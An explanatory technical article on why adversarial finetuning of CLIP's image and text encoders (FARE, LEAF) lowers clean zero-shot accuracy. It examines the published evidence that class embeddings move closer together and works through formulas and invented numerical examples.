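# Why adversarial finetuning lowers clean zero-shot accuracy in CLIP-style models: embedding collapse and class clustering

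## How CLIP classifies images and what adversarial finetuning changes

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It converts images and short texts into vectors in a shared space, where a photograph and a fitting description of it lie close together. It can perform zero-shot classification, which means sorting photographs into classes given only the class names, without any training on the task.

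An attacker can also easily make CLIP pick a wrong class by changing an image too slightly for a viewer to notice. The usual remedy is adversarial finetuning, further training of the finished model on inputs that an attack has altered to raise its loss (the error score that training reduces). This finetuning lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) tested the original CLIP and seven finetuned versions on 16 image datasets. On unaltered images, the original averaged 65.6% accuracy, while the finetuned versions averaged between 49.2% and 59.6%.

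One suspected cause of the lower clean accuracy is that finetuning that changes CLIP's text encoder can move the vectors for different classes closer together. "Embedding collapse" here means this partial shrinking of distances, and the classes do not merge into a single point.

### Two encoders, trained by contrast

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. The measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

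$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors ranges from −1 when they point in opposite directions to 1 when they point in the same direction, and it does not depend on their lengths.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows about a billion image-text combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. The loss falls when the real pairs become more similar relative to the mismatched ones. In effect, the model has to pick the right text for each image from all the texts in the batch, and the right image for each text from all the images. An encoder that gave two unrelated captions nearly the same embedding would do badly at this, so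 the pretraining loss penalises placing unrelated texts close together.

### The zero-shot rule

To classify an image $x$ into one of $K$ classes, one writes a prompt $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs it through the text encoder $\psi$. The result is the class embedding. The image goes through the image encoder $\phi$, and the predicted class is the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's:

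$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

In an invented example, a photograph of a husky has similarities of 0.27 to "dog", 0.25 to "wolf" and 0.19 to "cat", so CLIP classifies it as "dog". The margin, meaning the similarity to the correct class minus the similarity to the closest wrong one, is 0.02. Even this small margin produces a large difference in probability, because CLIP multiplies its similarities by a learned factor before converting them into probabilities. With the factor at 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues set, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.03%. The factor doesn't change the ranking of the classes.

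CLIP needs to compute the class embeddings only once per dataset and can then reuse them for every image. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. In their experiments on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded prompts added another 3.5. (ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish between them.) The images and the image encoder stayed the same, so the whole gain came from changes in the positions of the class embeddings.

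### Adversarial images and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial image is a slightly altered copy that the model misclassifies. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, define it by two conditions. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the altered image $z$ must receive some class other than $y$, and it must satisfy

$$\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single number in the image, so $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each number separately. Image files usually store each colour value of each pixel as an integer from 0 to 255, which the model rescales to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 2/255 therefore lets the attacker shift each colour value by at most 2 on the original scale. Schlarmann and colleagues call such changes completely imperceptible, whereas at 4/255 a viewer who looks closely could notice them. The attack is powerful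 because it can change every colour value at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them.

The standard way to find good shifts is projected gradient descent. It repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value that has passed the limit to that limit.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that a stated attack has altered within a stated limit. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 74.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet for the original CLIP ViT-L/14, but 0.0% robust accuracy under attack with a limit of 2/255.

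A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named, because a stronger attack can change many correct answers that a weak one does not. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with the TGA-ZSR finetuning method and found an average robust accuracy of 37.9% against projected gradient descent. The same model scored 0.07% against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. Cui and colleagues also trained a model with TGA-ZSR, using a larger perturbation limit, and measured 29.3% against two of AutoAttack's components. The near-total failure may therefore be specific to the first training run, or it may come from the AutoAttack components that Cui and colleagues left out.

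### The min-max objective

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the loss and $\delta$ is the alteration. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst permitted alteration of each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. Adversarial finetuning starts from the pretrained model's weights, and the extra training can be short. Schlarmann and colleagues went through ImageNet twice, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train the original CLIP.

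This objective has no separate term for clean images. It still limits the loss on them, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged, so the clean loss can never exceed the worst-case loss. A network with a worst-case loss near zero would therefore do well on clean images too. But Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying clean images does. When the worst-case loss stays high, training can give up some clean accuracy for better results under attack. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) calls this pattern by its common name, the accuracy-robustness trade-off.

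### FARE: holding on to the original embedding

The choice of $L$ determines what the model has to preserve. An early method for CLIP, TeCoA, uses the classification error on ImageNet's classes, so it needs the correct label of every training image. Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a loss without labels, under the name FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings):

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

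In this formula, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original image encoder, which stays frozen, and $\phi$ is the copy in training. The attack searches for the altered image $z$ whose embedding under $\phi$ is farthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The training step then updates $\phi$ to bring the two embeddings closer together. Because the original encoder computes the target from the image itself, training needs no labels, class names or text encoder. Any collection of images would work, and Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet only to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

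Because the attacker can again choose $z=x$, the loss also limits how far the clean image's embedding can drift. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if finetuning moves an image's embedding by a distance $d$, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2d$ divided by the length of the longer of the old and new embeddings. If that length is 10, the husky photograph, with its margin of 0.02, is certain to keep its label as long as $d$ is below 0.05, or half a percent of the embedding's length. This bound covers the worst case, and many larger drifts would not change the label.

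### Which vectors can move

The zero-shot rule compares an image embedding with class embeddings, and each kind comes from its own encoder. If $u$ is the image embedding scaled to length 1, and $c_y$ and $c_j$ are the embeddings of the correct class and its closest rival, scaled likewise, then

$$\text{margin}=u\cdot(c_y-c_j)$$

Training the image encoder changes $u$. It cannot change $c_y$ or $c_j$, because the class embeddings depend on the text encoder and the prompts alone. Training the text encoder does the reverse. Either change can turn the husky into a wolf, as these invented numbers show:

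| | dog | wolf | cat | Answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.19 | dog | 0.02 |
| Image embedding has moved | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | wolf | −0.01 |
| Class embedding of "wolf" has moved | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.19 | wolf | −0.01 |

All three similarities shift in the second row, but only for this photograph, while in the third row only the "wolf" column shifts, but for every photograph the model compares with "wolf".

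Most robust versions of CLIP belong in the second row. Xing and colleagues describe finetuning only the image encoder as the mainstream approach, and the versions that Cui and colleagues compared were made this way. Their clean accuracy fell by 6 to 16 percentage points although their class embeddings did not change, so embedding collapse cannot have contributed to those losses. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start instead of finetuning one, but they too kept the text encoder frozen, after first training it on clean data.

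A few studies have also trained the text encoder. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, trained both encoders on altered images together with texts in which an attack had replaced words. Xing and colleagues unfroze the text encoder in a side experiment, but their attack altered only images. Unfreezing it lowered average clean accuracy over 14 datasets from 55.8% to 53.8%, and robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 37.7% to 33.9%. They suspect "unnecessary distortion of the text encoder", but they did not measure how the distances between classes changed.

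The cleanest separation of the two cases comes from Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, who carried the FARE objective over to text and finetuned the text encoder by itself on sentences with small spelling changes, a method they named LEAF. Because they trained the two encoders separately, they could combine them freely. For ViT-L/14 they measured 76.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet with both original encoders, 74.7% with only the image encoder replaced by a robust one, 73.4% with only the text encoder replaced, and 72.6% with both. (Their figure for the original model is slightly higher than the one in *Robust CLIP*.)

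Replacing only the text encoder leaves each image's original CLIP embedding unchanged, so the 3.0-point loss must come from the class embeddings. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether those embeddings moved closer together or changed in some other way. Replacing only the image encoder leaves the class embeddings unchanged, but accuracy still falls by 1.7 points. What lowers clean accuracy in each case?

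## How a CLIP text encoder is trained against spelling changes

The text encoder that lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.0 points was trained with LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), which Abad Rocamora and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. LEAF uses only captions to train the encoder to give a misspelt caption nearly the same embedding as the correct one.

Without training against spelling changes, one or two wrong characters can change a text's embedding a lot. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used an attack to change two characters in a caption about a grizzly bear, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated an image of a footballer.

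An attack called Charmer can defeat defences that work roughly like a spelling corrector, which might otherwise seem a simpler remedy. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested Charmer against two such defences on BERT, a language model used to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and the attack succeeded every time. When the attack had to follow five rules, such as leaving the first and last letters of each word alone and using only lowercase English letters, one of the defences held its success rate to 0.96%. Dropping the lowercase rule alone raised the rate to 98.09%.

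### Edits instead of small shifts

An attack on an image can shift every colour value slightly, but a character can't be changed by a small amount, so text attacks need another measure of size. LEAF uses edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one text into another. "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are all at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2. The largest distance the attacker may use is $k$.

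The caption "a grey kitten" has 13 characters, including spaces, and 14 gaps before, between and after them, which makes 27 slots for an edit. An edit can replace or delete a character, or insert a new one in a gap. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are up to 2,727 ways to make one edit and almost eight million ways to make two, though some of them produce the same text.

### The TextFARE loss

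LEAF's loss is the text version of the FARE loss:

$$L_{\text{TextFARE}}(\psi,t)=\max_{\substack{d_{\text{Lev}}(t,t')\le k\\ t'\in C(t)}}\ \big\|\psi(t')-\psi_{\text{Org}}(t)\big\|_2^2$$

$t$ is a caption and $t'$ is an edited version of it. $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the edit distance, and $C(t)$ is the set of edited captions that the attack's rules allow. As in FARE, $\psi_{\text{Org}}$ is the frozen original encoder and $\psi$ is the copy being trained.

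Each training step pulls the embedding of the worst permitted edit of a caption towards the original encoder's embedding of the unedited caption. The loss doesn't use images, so the text encoder can be trained separately from the image encoder.

### How the attack chooses an edit

LEAF samples candidates in two stages because finding the true maximum would mean trying every permitted edit of every caption at every training step. Its search size, $\rho$, is the number of candidates in each stage.

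Suppose $\rho$ is 3 and the caption is "a grey kitten". The attack first picks three of the 27 slots at random and puts a space in each, which gives three altered captions. It runs them through the encoder and keeps the slot with the highest loss. It then picks three random characters, tries each of them in that slot in place of the space, and again keeps the caption with the highest loss. The losses below are invented:

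| Stage | Candidate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Space in place of "e" | a gr y kitten | 18 |
| Space in the middle of "kitten" | a grey kit ten | 25 |
| Space in place of "k" | a grey itten | 34 |
| "x" in place of "k" | a grey xitten | 31 |
| "7" in place of "k" | a grey 7itten | 36 |
| "m" in place of "k" | a grey mitten | 40 |

The attack uses the space only to find a sensitive slot. If $k$ is 1, the attack ends here with "a grey mitten". If $k$ is 2, it repeats both stages, starting from that phrase. The pseudocode picks the final character only from the alphabet, so this attack inserts and replaces characters but never deletes one, although the edit distance would allow deletions.

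With $\rho=1$, the attack draws one random slot and one random character, so the result is a random typo. With a larger $\rho$, the attack is stronger because it keeps the most damaging of more candidates. For this caption, one draw has about a 4% chance of hitting the slot where a space does the most damage, and 50 independent draws have about an 85% chance. For a 60-character caption, which has 121 slots, 50 draws have only about a 34% chance.

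The slot where inserting a space raises the loss most may not be the worst slot for other characters, so LEAF can miss the maximum loss even when $\rho$ is large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the true maximum for 100 news texts by trying every possible single edit. The highest loss that LEAF found came closer to this maximum as $\rho$ rose.

### The semantic constraint

The winning edit in the table changes the caption's meaning. An encoder makes no mistake when it gives captions about a kitten and a mitten different embeddings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran into the same problem when they attacked an image generator with two edits per caption. One attack changed "bear" to "beer" and "grass" to "brass" in the grizzly caption. In other captions, "stop" became "shop" and "bananas" became "bandanas". The generator drew what the altered captions described, so the attack had changed the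 request without exposing a fault in the encoder.

The remedy is a semantic constraint borrowed from work by Chanakya and colleagues on image generators. It rejects edits that create new English words, according to a standard word list. Under this constraint, the attack on the grizzly caption produced "!rizzly" and "grads" instead. "Grads" is a real word, but the list doesn't contain it. In the kitten example, the constraint rules out "mitten", and the attack picks "7itten".

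The paper gives two versions of the rule. The text bans edits that create new English words, while the pseudocode accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of English words. Both versions reject "beer", which is a new word and leaves the count unchanged. The ban would permit an extra space between two words, since it creates no new word, but the pseudocode rejects it because the count stays the same. Replacing the space between "sea" and "on" in "the sea on a sunny day" with an "s" gives "the season a sunny day". The ban would reject this edit because "season" is a new word, but the pseudocode accepts it because there is one word fewer. The appendix presents the pseudocode as the check used in training, so the counting rule is probably the one that was applied.

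Both stages of the attack apply the check. If a candidate fails, the attack restores the caption from before that edit, so the encoder trains on the unedited caption when every candidate fails.

### Speed compared with Charmer

Charmer also uses a space to find sensitive slots, but it tests every slot in the text. It keeps the $n$ most sensitive ones, then tries deletion and every character of the alphabet in each. The standard version uses $n=20$ and the fast one $n=1$. With an alphabet of 100 characters, the standard version runs about 2,050 altered captions through the encoder to make one edit to "a grey kitten", compared with 100 for LEAF with $\rho=50$.

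LEAF also tests the same number of candidate edits for every caption, whatever its length, so it can attack a whole batch at once with two passes through the encoder per edit. Charmer tests more candidates as the text gets longer, which makes batches harder to process.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether the search that needs less compute weakens the training by finetuning a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, with each attack. They trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) with $k=1$ and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then measured accuracy on AG-News, a collection of news texts in four topics, and attacked every model with the standard version of Charmer.

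| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, $n=20$ | 76.70% | 60.17% | 118.19 |
| Charmer, $n=1$ | 76.37% | 60.20% | 15.17 |
| LEAF, $\rho=50$ | 76.63% | 59.80% | 3.23 |
| LEAF, $\rho=20$ | 76.87% | 58.30% | 1.83 |

With $\rho=50$, LEAF comes within half a point of Charmer's robust accuracy and takes about one thirty-seventh of the standard version's time. The paper calls LEAF an order of magnitude faster than the fast version of Charmer, but by these figures it is 4.7 times as fast with $\rho=50$ and 8.3 times with $\rho=20$. The comparison covers only one epoch on a small model, so longer training with Charmer might have produced a more robust encoder.

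### The training run

For their main models, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the first 80,000 captions of DataComp-small, a public image-text dataset. They trained for 30 epochs in batches of 128, or 18,750 steps, with $k=1$, $\rho=50$ and the semantic constraint. The learning rate rose to a maximum of $10^{-5}$ over the first 1,400 steps and then declined. Each text encoder needed only one GPU. At the speeds measured on the small model, the attacks in one run would take about 17 hours with LEAF and 26 days with standard Charmer.

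The training roughly halved the loss on news texts. For ViT-L/14, the worst single edits that Charmer found moved the embedding by a squared distance of 82.6 before training and 41.7 after. Charmer could create new English words in this test, so the improvement extends beyond the kinds of edits used in training. The training also moved the embeddings of unedited texts, to a squared distance of 6.8 from the original encoder's embeddings.

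### The gain in robustness

In their main result, on AG-News with one edit per text, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used ViT-L/14 with the robust FARE image encoder and measured robust accuracy of 44.5% with the original text encoder and 63.2% with the LEAF one (63.3% in the paper's introduction). Clean accuracy on the same texts fell only from 78.7% to 78.0%. Two larger models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, gained 15.8 and 13.4 points of robust accuracy. LEAF also helped against more edits than were used in training. With four edits, the original ViT-L/14 text encoder got almost no answers right, while the LEAF version still got some right.

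In a task that required finding the image that belongs to a caption, ViT-L/14 with its original image and text encoders ranked the right image first for 49.1% of unaltered captions, compared with 48.7% when both encoders were robust. After an attack with two edits, accuracy fell to 30.7% with the original encoders and 40.2% with the robust ones.

An attacker chooses the edits in these tests, and many contain digits and symbols that people rarely type by accident. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) tried more ordinary changes on the LEAF ViT-H/14 model that Abad Rocamora and colleagues had released. They used 190 search queries to rank about a million video stills, then changed the queries and compared the rankings. The LEAF model was among the most stable of the seven they tested, and did particularly well with typos, punctuation and changes of case. Its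 rankings still changed considerably when queries were paraphrased or cut down to a few keywords.

With the original image encoder, LEAF lowers clean accuracy on AG-News by 0.5 points, compared with 3.0 points on ImageNet. The loss may be smaller partly because LEAF cannot move the class embeddings in the AG-News test. The input is a text, and a single picture represents each of the four topics, so the class embeddings come from the image encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran a version with short phrases such as "Business News" instead of pictures, so that the class embeddings came from the text encoder. In that version, LEAF lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, from 54.8% to 53.5%. The larger loss fits the idea that moving the class embeddings causes part of the damage, but the difference is small, and the two versions start from very different accuracies. On ImageNet, LEAF moves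 the embeddings of all 1,000 classes.

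## The measured fall in clean accuracy and in distance between classes

ViT-L/14 lost two to three points of clean ImageNet accuracy with the main LEAF text encoder, but far more with other encoders from the same paper. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran the training twelve times without the semantic constraint, which rejects edits that create new English words. The worst of these runs lost 21.4 points. In a separate and much smaller measurement, the embeddings of ten ImageNet classes moved closer together as the training attack grew stronger. These two results are the main evidence that embedding collapse is a cause of the lost accuracy.

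### Twelve runs without the semantic constraint

The twelve runs combine six search sizes, from $\rho=1$ to $\rho=50$, with one or two edits per caption ($k$). A larger $\rho$ makes the attack stronger. All twelve models are ViT-L/14 and share the same robust FARE image encoder. The baseline pairs that image encoder with CLIP's original text encoder, so any difference from the baseline comes from the text encoder.

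| $k$ | $\rho$ | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 74.7 (0.0) | 46.7 | 78.7 | 57.6 (+13.1) |
| 1 | 2 | 74.5 (−0.2) | 46.5 | 78.3 | 60.7 (+16.2) |
| 1 | 5 | 72.0 (−2.7) | 45.4 | 78.7 | 62.9 (+18.4) |
| 1 | 10 | 70.1 (−4.6) | 43.7 | 78.6 | 64.8 (+20.3) |
| 1 | 20 | 67.5 (−7.2) | 43.5 | 78.0 | 65.2 (+20.7) |
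| 1 | 50 | 65.5 (−9.2) | 42.0 | 78.2 | 66.3 (+21.8) |
| 2 | 1 | 73.5 (−1.2) | 47.4 | 79.1 | 60.2 (+15.7) |
| 2 | 2 | 73.3 (−1.4) | 46.5 | 78.4 | 63.3 (+18.8) |
| 2 | 5 | 67.4 (−7.3) | 42.4 | 79.1 | 65.4 (+20.9) |
| 2 | 10 | 60.4 (−14.3) | 36.3 | 78.8 | 67.0 (+22.5) |
| 2 | 20 | 55.3 (−19.4) | 32.3 | 78.0 | 66.7 (+22.2) |
| 2 | 50 | 53.3 (−21.4) | 30.5 | 78.0 | 67.8 (+23.3) |

The figures are percentages, with changes from the baseline in brackets. The image attack can shift each colour value by up to 2/255, and the text attack is Charmer with one edit. The baseline comes from another table in the paper, which lists a different image attack. One model appears in both tables with the same figure, 46.0%, so the comparison is probably sound.

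Training on random typos barely lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, which stayed at the baseline's 74.7% with one edit and $\rho=1$. Accuracy then fell with every increase in $\rho$, for both one and two edits. The worst model misclassifies 46.7% of unaltered images, compared with 25.3% for the baseline. Its accuracy is 23.1 points below the original CLIP's, and the robust image encoder accounts for only 1.7 of those points.

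How the attack chose its edits affected accuracy more than how many it made. Two random edits per caption lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while a single edit chosen with $\rho=50$ lowered it by 9.2. Two edits chosen with $\rho=50$ lowered it by 21.4 points, about twice the sum of the other two drops.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report one figure per setting and no repeats with other random seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The overall decline, however, is too large and too regular to be noise. Even with only 1,000 test images, the number they used for each of 13 other image datasets, the sampling error on each accuracy figure would be about 1.5 points.

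### The price of text robustness

Most of the gain in text robustness came from the weakest attack, one random typo per caption, which raised robust accuracy on AG-News from 44.5% to 57.6%. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 50 added another 8.7 points but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points. With two edits, the same increase in $\rho$ added 7.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 20.2 points.

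ImageNet accuracy fell much more sharply in the most robust runs. Every run that reached less than 64% robust accuracy on AG-News lost at most 2.7 points on ImageNet, and every run above 65% lost at least 7.2. One edit with $\rho=20$ and two edits with $\rho=5$ both gave about 67.5% on ImageNet and 65.3% on attacked news texts. With two edits, raising $\rho$ from 5 to 50 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 14.1 points and increased text robustness by 2.4 points.

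The table may understate the benefit of training with two edits, because the test attack makes only one. The benefit could be larger against an attacker who makes two.

One of the milder runs did about as well as the paper's main model. With two edits and $\rho=2$, the model scored 73.3% on clean ImageNet images and 63.3% on attacked news texts. The main model, trained with the semantic constraint, one edit and $\rho=50$, scored 72.6% and 63.2%. These differences are too small to rank the two models from single runs. But the milder attack didn't use the constraint, and it ran only 8 altered captions through the encoder for each training caption, compared with 100 for the main model. This level of text robustness therefore doesn't require a large loss of clean accuracy.

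### Attacked images

Robust accuracy on images fell too, to 42.0% in the strongest one-edit run and 30.5% in the strongest two-edit run, even though the image encoder never changed. Most of this drop follows from the lower clean accuracy, since an image the model already misclassifies also counts as an error under attack.

The baseline keeps 64% of its correct answers when an attacker alters the images. If the worst model kept the same share, its robust accuracy would be 34.0%. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for 13.6 of the 17.1 points of robust accuracy it lost, and the other 3.5 come from correct answers that are easier to overturn. In the one-edit runs, the models keep between 62% and 64% of their correct answers under attack at every search size, so almost all of their loss in robust accuracy comes from lower clean accuracy.

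### News topics with pictures as classes

The same text encoders lost almost no accuracy on unaltered news texts. Clean accuracy on AG-News stayed between 78.0% and 79.1% in all twelve runs, compared with 78.7% for the baseline. The model whose ImageNet accuracy fell by 21.4 points lost 0.7 points on AG-News.

The AG-News classes, unlike those in ImageNet, are pictures, so their embeddings come from the image encoder. All twelve models share that encoder, so the distances between the four topics are the same in every run.

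This result is evidence against the idea that ImageNet accuracy fell because the training damaged the text encoder in general. An encoder that no longer separated texts by meaning couldn't sort news as well as before. The result is weaker evidence that the distances between classes caused the different outcomes, because the tests also differ in other ways. Four broad topics are easier to tell apart than 1,000 classes that include more than a hundred breeds of dog. A news text also usually contains several words that indicate its topic, while ImageNet prompts differ only in the class name. An encoder that blurred fine distinctions could therefore do badly on ImageNet and still sort news well.

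A better comparison would keep the texts the same and change only where the class embeddings come from. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did something close to this with their main model on three collections of reviews: SST-2 and IMDB for films, and Yelp for businesses. Each has two classes, negative and positive. As with AG-News, one version uses pictures as classes and the other uses phrases, such as "Negative Review". The table gives clean accuracy in percent:

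| Reviews | Pictures, original CLIP | Pictures, robust model | Phrases, original CLIP | Phrases, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 71.2 | 71.9 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
| IMDB | 61.6 | 61.4 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Yelp | 80.9 | 82.0 | 59.9 | 56.7 |

With phrases as classes, accuracy fell on all three collections, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. With pictures, it rose on two and fell by 0.2 points on the third. Changes in the class embeddings would produce this pattern if they caused the loss. However, the picture version also replaces the image encoder with the robust one, so it changes two things at once. The phrase version also starts only a little above 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two equally common classes. The pattern does not hold in the larger models. With pictures, the robust ViT-H/14 lost 3.2 points on SST-2, 4.3 on IMDB and 1.1 on Yelp, and ViT-g/14 also lost accuracy on all three.

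Searching for images by caption requires finer distinctions than sorting news into four topics. The model ranks images for one caption at a time, so it never has to choose between text embeddings. Among the ViT-L/14 models trained with the semantic constraint, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 50 lowered the share of captions for which the right image ranked first from 49.3% to 48.7%. It lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, where the model does choose between text embeddings, from 74.7% to 72.6%. The larger fall on ImageNet again fits the suspicion about class embeddings, but both changes are small.

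### The distances between ten classes

To better understand why performance dropped, Abad Rocamora and colleagues examined the class embeddings in an appendix. They ran the prompt "a photo of a LABEL" through the text encoders for each of ten ImageNet classes and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The points became "more clustered" as $\rho$ and $k$ increased.

They also computed the mean pairwise distance, the average straight-line (L2) distance over all pairs of classes. For $K$ classes with prompts $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and a text encoder $\psi$, it is

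$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big\|\psi(t_i)-\psi(t_j)\big\|_2$$

The sum counts each pair once. The fraction in front divides it by the number of pairs, which is 45 for ten classes.

In an invented example with three classes, each embedding has only two numbers:

| | dog | wolf | cat | dog–wolf | wolf–cat | dog–cat | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (5, 4) | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
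| After training | (4, 3) | (4, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

Before training, the distances between the three pairs add up to 12, so their mean is 4. After training, every distance is half as long, so the mean is 2.

If training had instead moved all three points by the same amount in the same direction, $D$ would not have changed. $D$ measures how spread out the classes are, regardless of how far they have moved. The TextFARE loss, by contrast, penalises movement away from the original embeddings.

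Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that the mean pairwise distance "decreases significantly" as the training attack grows stronger. They don't describe a statistical test, so "significantly" probably means "by a lot". Clean accuracy also falls with stronger training attacks.

The ten classes form only 45 of the 499,500 pairs among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A model is most likely to confuse a class with its nearest neighbours, such as a similar breed of dog. If the ten classes were drawn at random, the chance of including any class along with its nearest neighbour would be at most 9%. A fall in the average distance between the ten classes can therefore show that mostly unrelated classes moved closer together, but it gives little information about the pairs where errors are most likely.

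A larger measurement would take little compute. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say they have published all the models trained for the paper. If these include the twelve unconstrained encoders, anyone could compute $D$ for all 1,000 classes by running 1,000 short prompts through each encoder, without using images.

The plot of clustered points is weaker evidence than the distance between classes. A ViT-L/14 class embedding has 768 dimensions and the plot shows only two, so points that are far apart can appear side by side. If ten classes were all equally far from one another, even the best two-dimensional projection would preserve only two ninths of their total squared distance. Some projection methods also stretch or shrink each plot by a different amount, so the spread in one plot is not reliably comparable with the spread in another.

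The description of the measurement does not specify whether $D$ was computed from the full embeddings or from the projected points. Using the projected points would make $D$ reflect the plot's distortions. The description also does not specify whether the embeddings were normalized to length 1 before the comparison. If they were not, $D$ could fall because the vectors became shorter, even if their directions and cosine similarities stayed the same.

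All twelve runs also used ViT-L/14, so we don't know how far the result extends to other models. In their main runs, which used the semantic constraint, Abad Rocamora and colleagues added a LEAF text encoder to three models that already had robust image encoders. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.1 points for ViT-L/14 and 1.8 for ViT-g/14, but did not fall for ViT-H/14, which is between the other two in size. If measurements showed that the classes in ViT-H/14 moved together as much as those in ViT-L/14, closeness alone could not explain the loss of accuracy.

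Even a complete set of distances would not show whether the fall in distance between classes causes the fall in accuracy. A stronger training attack changes many properties of the encoder at once, and any property that changes steadily with $k$ and $\rho$ will correlate with the falling accuracy. For example, the class embeddings may have drifted away from the images they should match, which could cause errors even if the distances between classes stayed the same. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the distances while keeping the training attack fixed, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not report one.

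## Why the training pulls class embeddings together

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how the distances between classes shrank but did not work out how the training causes this. One possible cause is the squared loss. When attacks on different captions produce the same text, the loss is lowest if the encoder gives that text an average of the captions' original embeddings, and this averaging can draw texts together.

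The derivation below is not in the LEAF paper. It assumes that the encoder's output for each text can be set independently, which isn't true of a real network because all texts pass through the same weights.

### The best output is an average

In the earlier example, the attack turned "a grey kitten" into "a grey 7itten". It could also turn "a grey mitten" into the same text. Training would then pull the embedding of "a grey 7itten" towards the original embeddings of both correct captions.

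More generally, suppose attacks on captions $t_1,\dots,t_n$ all produce the text $s$, and a share $w_i$ of these cases comes from caption $t_i$. The target for that caption is $y_i=\psi_{\text{Org}}(t_i)$. If the encoder's output for $s$ is $z$, the average loss on $s$ is

$$L(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\|z-y_i\|_2^2,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1$$

The gradient is $2\sum_i w_i(z-y_i)$, which is zero only at

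$$z^*=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i$$

If three quarters of the "7itten" cases come from "kitten", the best output lies a quarter of the way from the kitten embedding to the mitten embedding.

This blending occurs because the loss squares the distance. If the loss used the plain distance, the best output in this example would be the kitten embedding itself, because the average distance to two targets is smallest at the more common one. The LEAF paper reports no runs with such a loss, so it is unknown whether it would preserve the distances between classes in practice.

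### When one caption turns into another

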